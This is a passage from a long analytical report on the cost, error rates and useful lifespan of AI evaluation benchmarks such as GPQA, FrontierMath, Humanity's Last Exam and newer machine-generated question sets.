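| Expert checks | Error rate when models miss 10% of sound questions | Error rate when models miss 2% of sound questions |
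|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 71% |
| One | 14% | 45% |
| Two | 5% | 22% |
| Three | 2% | 8% |
| Four | 1% | 3% |

With the weaker models, two checks reduce the error rate to about 5%. With the stronger ones, three checks still leave 8%, so the organisers need a fourth. At GPQA's $25 per check, the cost of checking rises from $106 to $478 for each sound question that survives. An organiser who keeps last year's checking budget will publish a set with more errors this year, even with the same writers and fees.

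The example assumes that writers don't respond to the better models, but in practice they write harder questions. If the models still miss 10% of the sound ones, the error rate stays at a third. But writers are also more likely to get the answers to harder questions wrong. If that raised the share of submissions with wrong answers from 5% to 10%, the faulty share of questions that pass screening would rise from 33% to 51%. The example also assumes that models almost never share a writer's mistake, but they may well repeat one that is common in textbooks, and screening would then remove the faulty question.

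Screening can't fully explain FrontierMath's errors. Epoch's $7,500 reward for defeating o4-mini applied only to the fourth tier, yet the error rate was slightly higher in the other three. Long solutions also offer many chances for error. If each step of a 50-step solution has a 1% chance of containing an uncorrected slip, the solution has a 39% chance of containing at least one.

### When a flawed set is still useful

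David Rein, who led GPQA, argued that a question set with some wrong answers is still useful for comparing models that score below the maximum those errors allow. If 29% of the answers are wrong and models never match them, a perfect model scores 71%. A model that solves 60% of the remaining questions scores 42.6%, which is still higher than the 35.5% scored by a model that solves half of them.

The errors make the comparison less precise. In this example, they shrink a ten-point gap to about seven, so an evaluator would need nearly twice as many questions to measure it with the same confidence. Adding those questions may still be cheaper than cleaning up the set.

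FrontierMath supports Rein's argument. The ranking of models changed little after Epoch corrected or removed 42% of the problems, so the old version was mostly reliable for comparing models' mathematical ability.

The old version was a much less reliable measure of how much mathematics the models could do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reported that models had together solved 165 of the 290 private problems in the first three tiers, or 57%, at least once. It estimated that unlimited repeated runs would not raise the total above 70%. Allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that about 20% were probably beyond current models.

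Eight months later, Epoch had found errors in 43% of the problems in those tiers. Errors alone could account for all of the 30% that had seemed out of reach. Models may already have solved most of the sound problems by then. However, some of the 165 problems they solved were probably faulty, because a model can sometimes find the intended answer despite a small ambiguity.

The argument also weakens as models approach the maximum possible score. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the first three tiers of the old version. If no model could match a faulty answer, the maximum there was about 57%, so the best model already had little room to improve. On version 2, Claude Fable 5 scored 87%. Some of that increase comes from a better model and some from corrected answers, but the two scores don't show how much each contributed.

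Near the highest score that correct answers can earn, a weaker model can also outscore a stronger one by matching errors in the answer key. Suppose again that 29% of the key's answers are wrong. A model that solves 98% of the sound questions and matches none of the wrong answers scores 69.6%, while one that solves 90% of the sound questions and matches a third of the wrong answers scores 73.6%.

The ampoule question shows how this can happen without cheating. FutureHouse found slides online that could mislead a reader into accepting the one-hour limit, and noticed that AI research tools often made that mistake. A tool that relies on the slides earns a point that a tool reading the standard carefully would miss. Rein's argument works best when errors affect all models about equally, but this kind of error favours models that search the web less critically.

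### An hour of checking compared with a third of the set

Whether another check is worth paying for depends mostly on what the question has already cost. Suppose a third of a set is faulty. If the organisers find out only after release and discard those questions, they lose a third of what they spent. An extra hour of expert checking before release costs $100 a question at GPQA's rate, and could let them repair the faults instead. (Repairs cost extra, but so does finding out which questions to discard.)

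The table shows the money at stake per question in the original set and the share of faults the extra hour would have to catch to pay for itself. Prices are estimated or reported for each set, with a midpoint used for Humanity's Last Exam.

| Question set | Cost per question | Loss from discarding a third, per question | Share of faults the hour must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, full set | $220 | $73 | Can't pay for itself |
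| Humanity's Last Exam | $450 | $150 | 67% |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | $1,343 | $448 | 22% |
| APEX | $2,500 | $833 | 12% |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 (reward only) | $7,500 | $2,500 | 4% |

For Humanity's Last Exam, the extra hour of checking per question would have cost $250,000 across 2,500 questions, half as much as the prizes. To pay for itself, the check would have had to catch two-thirds of the faults, which is a lot to expect of one expert. However, this calculation ignores the harm of publishing misleading scores. An organiser who cares about that harm should be willing to pay for the check even when discarding questions is cheaper.

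The case for checking is much stronger for the expensive sets. Epoch had $2,500 at stake on each fourth-tier problem, which could have justified up to 25 hours of additional checking if the work caught every fault. One hour would probably have achieved very little, since the written solution to a problem can run to 13 pages. For the first three tiers, a check had to catch 22% of faults to break even, almost twice the share that second reviewers seem to have caught in 2024. Paying for another review of the same kind would therefore have lost money, but paying someone to work through the problem independently might have saved money.

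Models can also help organisers decide where to spend those hours. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) covers a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 5,406 questions from MMLU, the older general-knowledge test, to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the answer key. Experts could settle 63 of these cases. The answer key was wrong in all 63, and the models' answer was right in 61.

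One question was how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system would affect American net exports and GDP. The stored answer was that both would fall. All 12 models answered that net exports would fall and GDP would stay the same.

At $25 per expert check, checking only those 69 questions would cost $1,725, or about $27 per confirmed fault. Checking all 5,406 would cost about $135,000. However, an earlier expert review had already corrected 85 of the stored answers, and the models' answers unanimously contradicted only 34 of those, so relying on the models would have missed 60% of the known errors.

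The method is also least useful when a question set is new, because models that can't solve the sound questions will rarely agree on answers. By the time Epoch used AI to review FrontierMath in 2026, models could solve many of its problems. Later results suggest that the repairs worked, at least in the fourth tier. LLM Reference, a site that collects model scores, lists results of 97.6% and 100% on the 41 private problems that remain in that tier. A wrong answer on file would normally lower a model's score, so few can be left, unless the models that helped with the review made the same mistakes as the models tested.

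## 2026: unsolved problems and machine-written questions

By 2025, the most expensive questions were those their writers had to solve first. In 2026, Epoch AI instead paid mathematicians to describe unsolved problems, along with a way to recognise a correct answer. Other researchers had AI models, rather than people, write questions from published theorems, company filings and Wikipedia articles.

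### What a contributor delivers

In January, Epoch AI released a pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems with 14 problems, and by the end of July it had expanded the set to 50. Contributors usually propose something from their own research. Epoch AI's call for contributors, on the website of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, sets five conditions:

- Nobody knows a solution.
- At least two professional mathematicians have tried to find one.
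- A solution would deserve publication in at least a standard specialist journal.
- A typical laptop can check a proposed solution in under an hour.
- A solution that a program can check probably exists.

Epoch then offers a paid contract for the exact problem statement that models will receive, a write-up of the problem's history and significance, a short survey, and a verifier with documentation and test cases. The verifier is a program that decides whether a proposed solution is correct.

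Epoch has no standard fee. It pays according to how much work the package will take, which usually depends on how complicated the verifier is. Some verifiers only have to plug whole numbers into an equation, while others need specialised mathematical software. The problem's difficulty doesn't affect the fee, because the mathematicians who tried and failed to solve it did so on their own time. Paying by difficulty, as Epoch offered to do for ordinary FrontierMath problems, would reward contributors for something they didn't produce.

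Contributors can keep working on the open problems they submit, so they also give up less than the mathematicians who wrote fourth-tier FrontierMath problems. Those mathematicians could earn $7,500 per problem but had to keep a finished result secret. At $100 an hour, $7,500 would pay for 75 hours, so an open problem is cheaper if preparing its package takes less than about two full-time weeks.

### Checking an answer that nobody has

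Some mathematical objects are very hard to find but easy to check. One of the problems asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. To check a proposed grid, a program has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows, which a laptop can do in seconds. The number of possible grids has more than 134,000 digits, so a program can't try them all.

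Other problems require a method that works for every whole number. No program can test every case, so the verifier runs the submitted method on numbers that have no known construction and are too large for brute-force search. Passing is strong evidence of a general solution, but not a proof.

The person who writes a verifier for an unsolved problem has no correct answer to test it on. According to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI tests verifiers on variants of the problems with known solutions, and has both people and models review the code. Even so, its change log records that in July it removed two problems because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One of them, about knots, had been the pilot's example of a potential breakthrough. Epoch removed two others because a solution would not have mattered enough to mathematicians, and a fifth because it no longer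 believed that a small enough counterexample existed. Those five were roughly a tenth of all the problems it had published, and it had presumably paid for them.

Some of Epoch's problems may also be impossible. A program can confirm that an object has the right properties, but not that no such object exists. Epoch asked for problems with at least an 80% chance of being solvable as stated, although many contributors were very unsure of their estimates. It now thinks that at least 10% of the 50 problems, and probably less than 40%, have no solution a verifier could accept. That is between 5 and 20 problems, which raises the price of each solvable one by 11% to 67%. At the upper end, the 75 hours that $7,500 would buy fall to 45.

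The need for a verifier also shapes the subject matter. The set leans towards combinatorics and number theory, and leaves out work that mainly produces new theory. Epoch excludes searches for things that most mathematicians believe don't exist, such as a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. A proof of the hypothesis wouldn't qualify either, because Epoch's verifiers can't check proofs.

### Selling the verifiers

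The foundation Schmidt Sciences supported the pilot with a grant. Epoch also sells access to the verifiers on the same terms to anyone and uses the money to commission more problems. As of September 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer.

The problems are public, and anyone with a solution can email it to Epoch. A buyer can use the verifiers to check as many attempts as it likes without asking Epoch, which matters if it runs a model thousands of times. It could probably also use them to reward a model during training. Buyers must tell Epoch and the contributor about any success, and all three share the right to publish it.

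This arrangement is cleaner than the one for the first 300 FrontierMath problems, because OpenAI owns those problems and could see most of their solutions. Epoch owns the open problems, and buyers can't get the answers in advance because the problems are unsolved. The weakness is that the income depends on a single customer.

Once an open problem is solved, it can no longer be used as a test, because later models could look up the solution. It gives one clear result and then Epoch has to replace it, whereas an ordinary question can go on separating models for years. The set therefore can't produce a percentage score for each model. Instead, it provides what Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls a "denominator", a fixed list of problems against which to count AI's successes.

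### What AI has solved

When the pilot was released, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve the easier variants but showed little promise on the unsolved problems. Sometimes they identified a problem as open and stopped working on it.

The first solution came within two months. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who obtained it from GPT-5.4 Pro. The problem came from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to solve it. *AI for mathematics* (2026) identifies it as a Ramsey-style problem about hypergraphs. Three other models then solved it at least some of the time in Epoch's tests. Epoch removed the problem in July, judging it not notable enough, although Brian was planning to publish the solution.

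Epoch AI reported that AI had solved three of the problems by 31 July. In August a team of three people and Anthropic's model Claude found the Hadamard matrix, which Epoch provisionally counted as a fourth AI solution.

Epoch had more trouble classifying another August result, a polynomial with a set of symmetries called the Mathieu group M23. It had rated that problem a potential major advance, the second-highest of its four levels. One of the people who solved it said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions, so Epoch credited humans. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for solutions in which AI was instrumental but not autonomous, and moved several problems into that group. It suggests counting these as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories. The count of four is therefore low, and it predates the largest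 releases of AI mathematics that autumn.

### Erdős problems and the price of an attempt

A problem set that Epoch AI released in September avoids the cost of custom verifiers. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes its 68 conjectures, all from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 that were still unsolved. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, so people only have to get the statement of each conjecture right. Fifty statements came from an existing Google library. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.

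Requiring proofs in Lean produces this saving for the organisers but makes the task harder for the models. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite.

Epoch's budget for running each model is $300 per problem, more than the $220 that GPQA spent on writing and checking each question in 2023. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems on its official run, which cost roughly $20,000. Four other models solved none on their official runs. Extra attempts with larger budgets brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five and the cost to more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

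Those were the results on 1 September. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and that many of the solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

### How long the supply may last

A quarter of the problems in a carefully chosen set were solved in about two months, and famous problems are being solved quickly too. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, more than mathematicians had resolved between 1992 and 2025. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic resolved the Riemann hypothesis, working with internal Claude models.

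If another 32 are solved every six months, the remaining 68 will last about 13 months. If instead 32% of what remains is solved every six months, about 15 will be left after two more years. Those still unsolved are probably harder than average, which would slow progress, but the models are also improving.

OpenAI's October release suggests what it costs to use up unsolved problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published results on 372. They very roughly estimate that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost the same, the total was $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $10,800 per result including the failures. For comparison, Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 Erdős problems moved from open to solved on Bloom's site over the 20 months to August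 2025, and mathematicians had solved some of those years before.

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) has warned that good open problems are being mined "in a non-renewable fashion". Anyone can invent an unsolved problem, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but Tao compares most such problems to seawater around a country short of drinking water. They lead to no further insight, or are so easy or so close to impossible that people would learn little from them.

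Test-makers can be less choosy than mathematicians, because a dull problem is still useful for testing if strong models solve it and weaker ones don't. Bloom passed over almost 600 unsolved Erdős problems when choosing the 68. But test-makers will also run short of problems if most new ones are trivial or hopeless, and nobody knows whether an unsolved problem is trivial, hopeless or somewhere in between until someone has paid for a serious attempt.

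Epoch can still use solved problems to compare models, but only those whose training data ends before the solutions appeared. This stops working once all the models worth comparing are newer than the solutions.

### Turning theorems into questions

Mathematicians publish new solved problems all the time. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EternalMath*, use them as raw material, so that nobody has to be paid to think up a question:

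1. They collect about 400 recent papers, looking for theorems that tell the reader how to calculate something.
2. A model turns a theorem into a question template with blanks for the numbers, usually two or three templates per paper.
3. A model writes a Python script that fills in the blanks and calculates the answer from the theorem.
4. Software runs the script, throws out anything that fails its checks, and removes questions too similar to those in public test sets.
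5. Five frontier models try the questions, and the researchers drop any that all five consistently solve.
6. Experts work through a random sample of 100 questions from scratch and compare their answers with the stored ones.

One of the papers gives a formula for the "energy" of a network built from all the ways of ordering *n* objects, where *n* is prime. The script picks a prime such as 181 and computes 2¹⁸⁰ × 180!, a number with 384 digits. A model that hasn't learned the formula has to derive it.

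Experts still did the expensive thinking, but universities paid for it and journals often checked that it was right. The remaining cost is running the models, which Ma and colleagues put at less than $10 per finished problem. They compare this with the prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam, which came to $200 per final question, at least 20 times as much.

That comparison leaves out the time experts spent on EternalMath. If each of the 100 sample problems took two hours to rework at $100 an hour, that time was worth $20,000. Spread over the 891 templates, it would add about $22 to each, more than double the model fees. The audit was worth doing because a script based on a misread theorem will run without errors and produce a wrong answer every time. The experts agreed with 98 of the 100 answers, but with a sample of that size, the true error rate could be as high as about 7%.

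When Ma and colleagues tested models on the questions, GPT-5.2 came first with 49.4%, and most other models scored below 40%. Giving models the relevant theorem and definitions helped only slightly. This is surprising for questions that a formula should answer, but Ma and colleagues think the models struggled mainly with long chains of reasoning.

Newer models will probably do better, but the organisers can then repeat the process with newer papers and stronger screening models. Model fees are low enough to make that affordable. Even if nine in ten candidates were too easy, the cost per question would rise from $10 to $100. Errors are a bigger worry, because tougher screening would push the share of faulty questions above the 2% found in the audit, and the organisers would need experts to find them.

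### Cheap to write, still expensive to check

The model fees for an accepted question in *FinInteract* were even lower, at $0.31, or about $54 for the whole set of 173. GPT-5 wrote questions with two defensible answers about company filings. For example, a question about Meta's operating income could refer to the whole company or to one division. A model then tried each question ten times without being told which reading was intended. If it reached the intended reading and answer at least twice, the question was rejected.

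The best model on the full set scored 28.9%, but models got 90% to 95% right once they knew which figure the user wanted. They failed because they didn't ask the right question, or asked it and still gave the wrong figure. This is useful to test in an assistant, but the low score is weak evidence about the limits of a model's financial knowledge. People shown only the question and the passage also picked the unintended reading 66% of the time.

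*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) automated the writing of rubrics like those that professionals wrote for APEX. Claude Opus 4.8 followed links outward from 48 Wikipedia articles, grouped the linked topics into 144 research tasks, and wrote a criterion for each link it kept. It produced 44,102 criteria for $1,610.61 in model fees, or $11.18 per task and less than four cents per criterion, compared with about $86 per criterion for APEX.

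The best system, Claude Opus 5, achieved 57% coverage. But each task has about 306 criteria, hidden from the system writing the report, and each one tests whether the report covers the relationship between two Wikipedia topics. A good specialist would leave out many of those relationships on purpose. APEX's experts chose criteria because they mattered to a client or patient, and that judgement accounts for much of the difference in price. Huang and colleagues found close agreement between their automated marking and human marking, but that only shows that the criteria are clear enough to apply.

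The table adds the cost of having experts check everything, at $100 an hour. This assumes two hours to rework an EternalMath problem, ten minutes for each of two reviewers to check a FinInteract question, and one minute to check each criterion in DRBench Pro.

| Question set | Model fees per question or task | Full expert check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EternalMath | Under $10 | $200 | About $210 |
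| *FinInteract* | $0.31 | $33 | About $34 |
| DRBench Pro | $11.18 | $510 | About $522 |

A fully checked EternalMath problem would cost about as much as a GPQA question. Writing took only about a quarter of the expert time for GPQA, so using a model to write the questions for free would have reduced the $200 in David Rein's breakdown to $150. Using models saves much more when writing costs more than checking, as with research mathematics, or when the organiser is willing to check only a sample.

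### When people can no longer check the answers

Hiring experts to check machine-written questions works only as long as the experts can understand them. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that experts are losing this ability. They describe a "post-comprehension regime" in which people can't reliably write questions that challenge the best models, confirm a reference answer, judge a long solution as a whole, or tell a hard question from a badly posed one. Any one of these failures would undermine ordinary testing.

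The history of mathematics tests gives the argument some support. Models took about three years to score above 90% on a set of school arithmetic problems, but one scored 93.3% on a 2025 competition as soon as the problems came out. An AI-assisted review also found many faulty problems in FrontierMath that its experts had approved.

But people don't have to understand a solution if a program can check it. Nobody needs to read 1.2 million lines of Lean to know that a proof is correct, if someone has read the statement it proves. Open Problems and the Erdős set both rely on programs to check solutions, so they can contain problems far harder than any their organisers could solve.

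Marro and colleagues propose a remedy for questions that have no such program. Models write the questions, answer them and look for mistakes in each other's answers. The human expert only has to decide whether a specific alleged mistake is real, for example whether a counterexample breaks a claimed step. This can be manageable even when a 50-page proof is too hard to check in full.

A model first writes a question and its own answer. If any other model finds a genuine fault in either, the question is dropped. Another model then answers the question, and the model that wrote it must accept that answer or point to an error. The two can debate for up to five turns each, and then the remaining models vote. If the vote is not unanimous, a human decides.

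The results go into a rating formula. If a solver has strength *s* and a question has difficulty *d*, the chance that the solver's answer survives is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its strength *s* equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance when *s* is one point higher. The difficulty is estimated from which models fail the question, so nobody has to label it as hard.

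Marro and colleagues had eight models write 352 mathematics questions and answer one another's, producing 2,464 answers. Model fees were about $3,300, and human judging took about 90 hours. At $100 an hour, the total would be about $12,300, or $35 per question written and somewhat more per question kept. At the same rate, having an expert spend an hour on every answer would have cost $246,400.

The rankings agreed well with those from three mathematics competitions (correlations of 0.82 to 0.85). But the eight models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and almost any mathematics test would put those two in the right order. The four strongest models clustered at the top. The problem with saturated tests is that they don't separate models like these. Because the best models have nearly mastered the three competitions, agreement with the competition rankings can't show that the method separates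 them.

Marro and colleagues also replaced the human judges with weaker models, to imitate people judging systems cleverer than themselves. The rankings barely changed, even with GPT-3.5 as the judge. This is encouraging, but people with master's degrees or doctorates could still settle the disputes in the experiment, so it doesn't show what happens with disputes that such people can't settle.

An answer can also survive because every critic makes the same mistake. When two strong models' answers to the same question both survived, they contradicted each other at most 0.4% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5. The strong models may have been right more often, but models that share a misconception also agree, and the contradiction rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

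The test also can't include questions that all the models find too hard, because a question gets in only if the model that wrote it can give an answer that withstands criticism. Unsolved problems don't have this limit, but they need a program that can recognise a solution. Legal memos and treatment plans have no such program, and often no single step that an opponent could prove wrong, so organisers still have to pay professionals to judge the whole thing.

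## What the price buys as models improve

The price of a question doesn't show how long it will stay useful. A $7,500 problem is a bargain if it separates the best models for ten years, but very expensive if they all solve it within a month. Question sets can be compared by their cost per useful month, which is the total cost divided by the number of months between release and saturation.

Greg Burnham said on Epoch AI's podcast in May 2026 that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, dates from the end of 2023 and that models only really saturated it in the winter of 2025. The set cost about $120,000, or about $5,000 a month over two years of use.

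For the other sets, saturation means that the best model scores 90%, roughly the level at which MMLU stopped separating frontier models. Humanity's Last Exam is still not saturated 22 months after its release in January 2025. OpenAI's o1 had the best score at release, 8.3%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both with tools. The best score on Phan and colleagues' leaderboard in November 2026 was 54.8%.

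AI models had nearly solved FrontierMath's fourth tier 14 months after its release. The best score was about 5% when the tier came out on 11 July 2025, according to 量子位, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

| Question set | Cost without staff | Useful life | Cost per useful month | Margin of error on a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | $120,000 | 24 months | $5,000 | ±7 points (Diamond) |
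| Humanity's Last Exam | $663,000–$957,000 | 22 months so far | $30,000–$44,000 | ±2 points |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | $420,000 | 14 months | $30,000 | ±14 points |

The range for Humanity's Last Exam covers prizes, reviewing, audits and model screening. The Tier 4 figure assumes that Epoch paid the full reward for all 50 problems and $45,000 in travel. Both are estimates, whereas GPQA's budget is published.

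Humanity's Last Exam has cost at least as much per month as Tier 4, but its monthly cost falls the longer it stays unsaturated. If it lasts three years, it will have cost between $18,000 and $27,000 a month.

The last column shows why the monthly cost isn't enough to compare the sets. Tier 4 has so few problems that it can only distinguish models whose scores are far apart. In autumn 2025, GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% by solving one more problem than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a difference that Epoch AI did not consider statistically significant. To match the precision of GPQA Diamond, Tier 4 would have needed 198 problems. At $7,500 each, those would have cost about $1.5 million, or $106,000 a month over the 14 months.

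### Where a useful life ends

The 90% threshold works well for GPQA. Six models in OpenAI's September table score between 92.6% and 96.0% on Diamond. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on Diamond but seven points lower on an index that combines many tests. At scores this high, the margin of error is about three points, nearly as wide as the gap between the best and worst of the six.

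The result for Tier 4 depends on a single problem. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 88%, or 36 of the 41 private problems that remained after the June 2026 corrections. 量子位 lists it at 90.2%, or 37 problems. If the higher score is right, Tier 4 reached the threshold around June, after 11 months, and cost $38,000 a month.

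A threshold of 50% would make Tier 4's useful life even shorter. GPT-5.5, available by early May 2026, scores about 75% on the corrected problems. Tier 4 scores therefore passed 50% within ten months, which puts the cost at $42,000 or more per month of useful life. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam had reached 48.4% in February 2026 and passed 50% by September at the latest.

Errors in the answer key can also make a question set appear to last longer. The original Tier 4 had errors in 38% of its problems, so scores on it might never have reached 90%. Humanity's Last Exam may have the same problem. The Alibaba team's repairs suggest that up to 33% of its questions have serious faults. If 33% do, a model that solved only the sound questions would score 67%, and Claude Fable 5.1, at 65.0%, would have almost no room to improve.

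The organisers expect models to reach this limit, which they call the "noise ceiling". In September 2026 they released an updated version of the exam, HLE-Rolling, with a year of corrections. They also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their held-out set. This is a cheap way to keep a question set useful for longer, because they had already paid for the replacements.

Starting the count at release has the opposite problem for a very hard set, because it includes months when hardly any model could solve anything. When Tier 4 launched, models had solved only three of its problems across all their attempts, and even those solutions relied on assumptions the models had not justified. Scores then rose from GPT-5 Pro's 13% to Claude Fable 5's 88% in about eight months. If only those months count as useful, each cost $52,500.

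The low early scores on Humanity's Last Exam are also hard to use because they partly reflect which models screened the questions. University of Sydney (2026) gives 2.7% for GPT-4o and 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the organisers had used both models for screening.

Buyers can't know these lifetimes when they agree a price. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% on their exam by the end of 2025, which was only slightly early. Epoch's forecast for Tier 4 was much further off. It once wrote beside its sample problems that AI might not solve some of the tier's problems for decades, but models had solved all of them after 14 months. A buyer who expected five years of use from Tier 4 would have budgeted $7,000 per month of use and ended up paying $30,000.

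### Longer work or scarcer experts

GPQA spent about $200 on expert time for each question, or two hours at $100 an hour. The reward for a Tier 4 problem was $7,500, about 37.5 times as much. How much of that increase paid for longer work, and how much for a higher hourly rate?

Epoch has not published how many hours the writers worked. According to 量子位, each writer spent several weeks on a short research project in their own field and turned the result into a problem. The table divides the $7,500 by three possible amounts of full-time work.

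| Time per Tier 4 problem | Hours compared with GPQA | Hourly rate | Rate compared with GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week (40 hours) | 20 times | $188 | 1.9 times |
| Two weeks (80 hours) | 40 times | $94 | 0.9 times |
| One month (160 hours) | 80 times | $47 | 0.5 times |

Even if a problem took only a week, longer work explains most of the price increase. If it took two weeks or more, the mathematicians earned less per hour than GPQA's scientists, so the extra hours explain the whole increase. The comparison also understates the effect of longer work, because GPQA's two hours include validation. Writing a question took only half an hour and cost about $50.

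Pay data from another market suggest the same. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) used records on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. They calculated the percentage by which each worker earned more per hour on an AI training and evaluation platform than in their main job. This premium averaged about 15% to 25%. After adjustment for field, credentials and experience, it was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter.

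If a GPQA scientist's $100 an hour is the rate for the easiest work, and a Tier 4 writer earns 28% more, the writer's rate is $128 an hour. At that rate, $7,500 pays for about 59 hours, 29 times as long as a GPQA question took. The higher rate multiplies the price by 1.28, and the longer work multiplies it by 29. For pay rate and time to contribute equally, each would have to be about six times the GPQA figure. A mathematician would need to earn $612 an hour and finish a problem in 12 hours, which is inconsistent with spending several weeks on it.

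The 28 points probably understate what scarce experts can charge, because adjusting for credentials and experience removes much of what makes them scarce. The remainder is mainly the extra pay that similar people get for harder tasks. Scarcity can also lead to a shortage of willing people instead of a higher wage, as David Rein found when recruiting for GPQA.

The data may also overstate the premium. They come from micro1, which recruits and vets experts for AI work and so, like Mercor, has a commercial interest in making expensive experts look necessary. The underlying study was still in preparation when Esposito and Zhang published. They report that the premium stays large after adjusting for how long a task takes, but don't give the adjusted figure. Completion time is also one of the three parts of their difficulty score, along with a difficulty rating and how much the quality of the work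 varies, so it is hard to separate the effect of difficulty from that of time.

None of the workers were mathematicians, and nobody tested whether a frontier model would fail the difficult tasks, so the data are only a rough check on the Tier 4 split. But the premium would have to be many times larger to overturn that split. FrontierMath's lower tiers fit the same pattern, since their hourly pay was lower than GPQA's but each question took much longer.

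If questions are expensive because they take a long time to write, a buyer can hire more people and get them sooner at about the same price each. But if they are expensive because very few people can write them, extra money mostly raises the fees.

### Why replacing questions may cost more and more

Esposito and Zhang think scarcity is the main constraint and build a model of it. In their model, a score equals the AI system's true quality, plus a systematic bias, plus random noise divided by the validity of the question set, so a less valid set produces noisier scores.

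Validity is the sum of what the individual questions contribute:

validity = sum of [weight × φ(difficulty − ability of the best model) × (1 − exposure)]

Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable a question has become, for example because it has leaked into training data. The function φ is highest when a question's difficulty equals the best model's ability, and it falls as the question gets easier or harder than that. Questions that every model solves or every model fails contribute little.

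Esposito and Zhang don't choose a formula for φ, but p × (1 − p) fits their description, where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. By this formula, a question provides 42% as much information when p is 88% as it does when p is 50%, and about 8% as much when p reaches 98%. This is roughly what happened to Tier 4 between spring and September 2026.

To stay informative, a set needs new questions about as difficult as the best model can handle. If C(difficulty) is the lowest cost of producing a question of a given difficulty, the replacement cost is about C(ability of the best model). Two properties of C then determine what happens as models improve:

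- If C′ is positive, harder questions cost more, so the replacement cost rises.
- If C″ is also positive, each further step in difficulty adds more to the cost than the step before, so the replacement cost accelerates.

For example, questions at four successive levels might cost $200, $400, $600 and $800. The cost rises by $200 from each level to the next, so C″ is zero. If they instead cost $200, $400, $800 and $1,600, the increases grow, so C″ is positive.

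Both properties are assumptions, as are the shape of φ and the rule that noise grows as validity falls. Esposito and Zhang prove that if these assumptions hold, old questions lose their value and replacing them gets more expensive. They use their pay data to support the assumption about cost, and the premium does suggest that harder work costs more per hour. But the 28 points are a gap between only two groups of tasks, so they can't show whether cost rises along a straight line or a curve.

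Even with better data, whether prices accelerate would depend on how difficulty is measured, because difficulty has no natural unit. Relabelling levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 1, 2, 4 and 8 puts the accelerating prices in the example on a straight line. The claim about acceleration has a definite meaning only once difficulty has a fixed scale, such as the number of months until a frontier model can solve a question. The claim that harder questions cost more holds on any scale that keeps the questions in the same order.

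That claim may still fail when organisers change the kind of question. Epoch's fees for unsolved problems depend mainly on how complicated the verifier is, so a much harder problem can cost the same as an easier one. The formula for validity also assumes each model has a single level of ability, but models are better at some tasks than others. Burnham describes an inexpensive example in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). At a staff retreat, colleagues laid out the parts of an IKEA product, gave models the instructions and asked in which step each part first appeared. The best models scored around 40%. People can probably do the task in well under half an hour, and writing it required no scarce expertise.

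Burnham thinks one person could still make an interesting visual test in a week, which would cost $4,000 at $100 an hour. He agrees that GPQA is "clearly saturated" and that its replacements will generally take more time and money. He advises giving up at least one feature of the old format: text-only questions, short tasks, easy marking or the requirement that human experts can do better than the models. Each of these changes can make a test harder without the expense of a scarcer expert, although some, such as human marking, bring other costs.

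### Why private funders may spend too little

Esposito and Zhang also argue that private organisations will spend less on good question sets than would be best for society. Regulators, companies choosing an AI system and the public all benefit from reliable scores, but the organisation that paid for the questions receives only part of that benefit. They call this part α, a fraction between 0 and 1.

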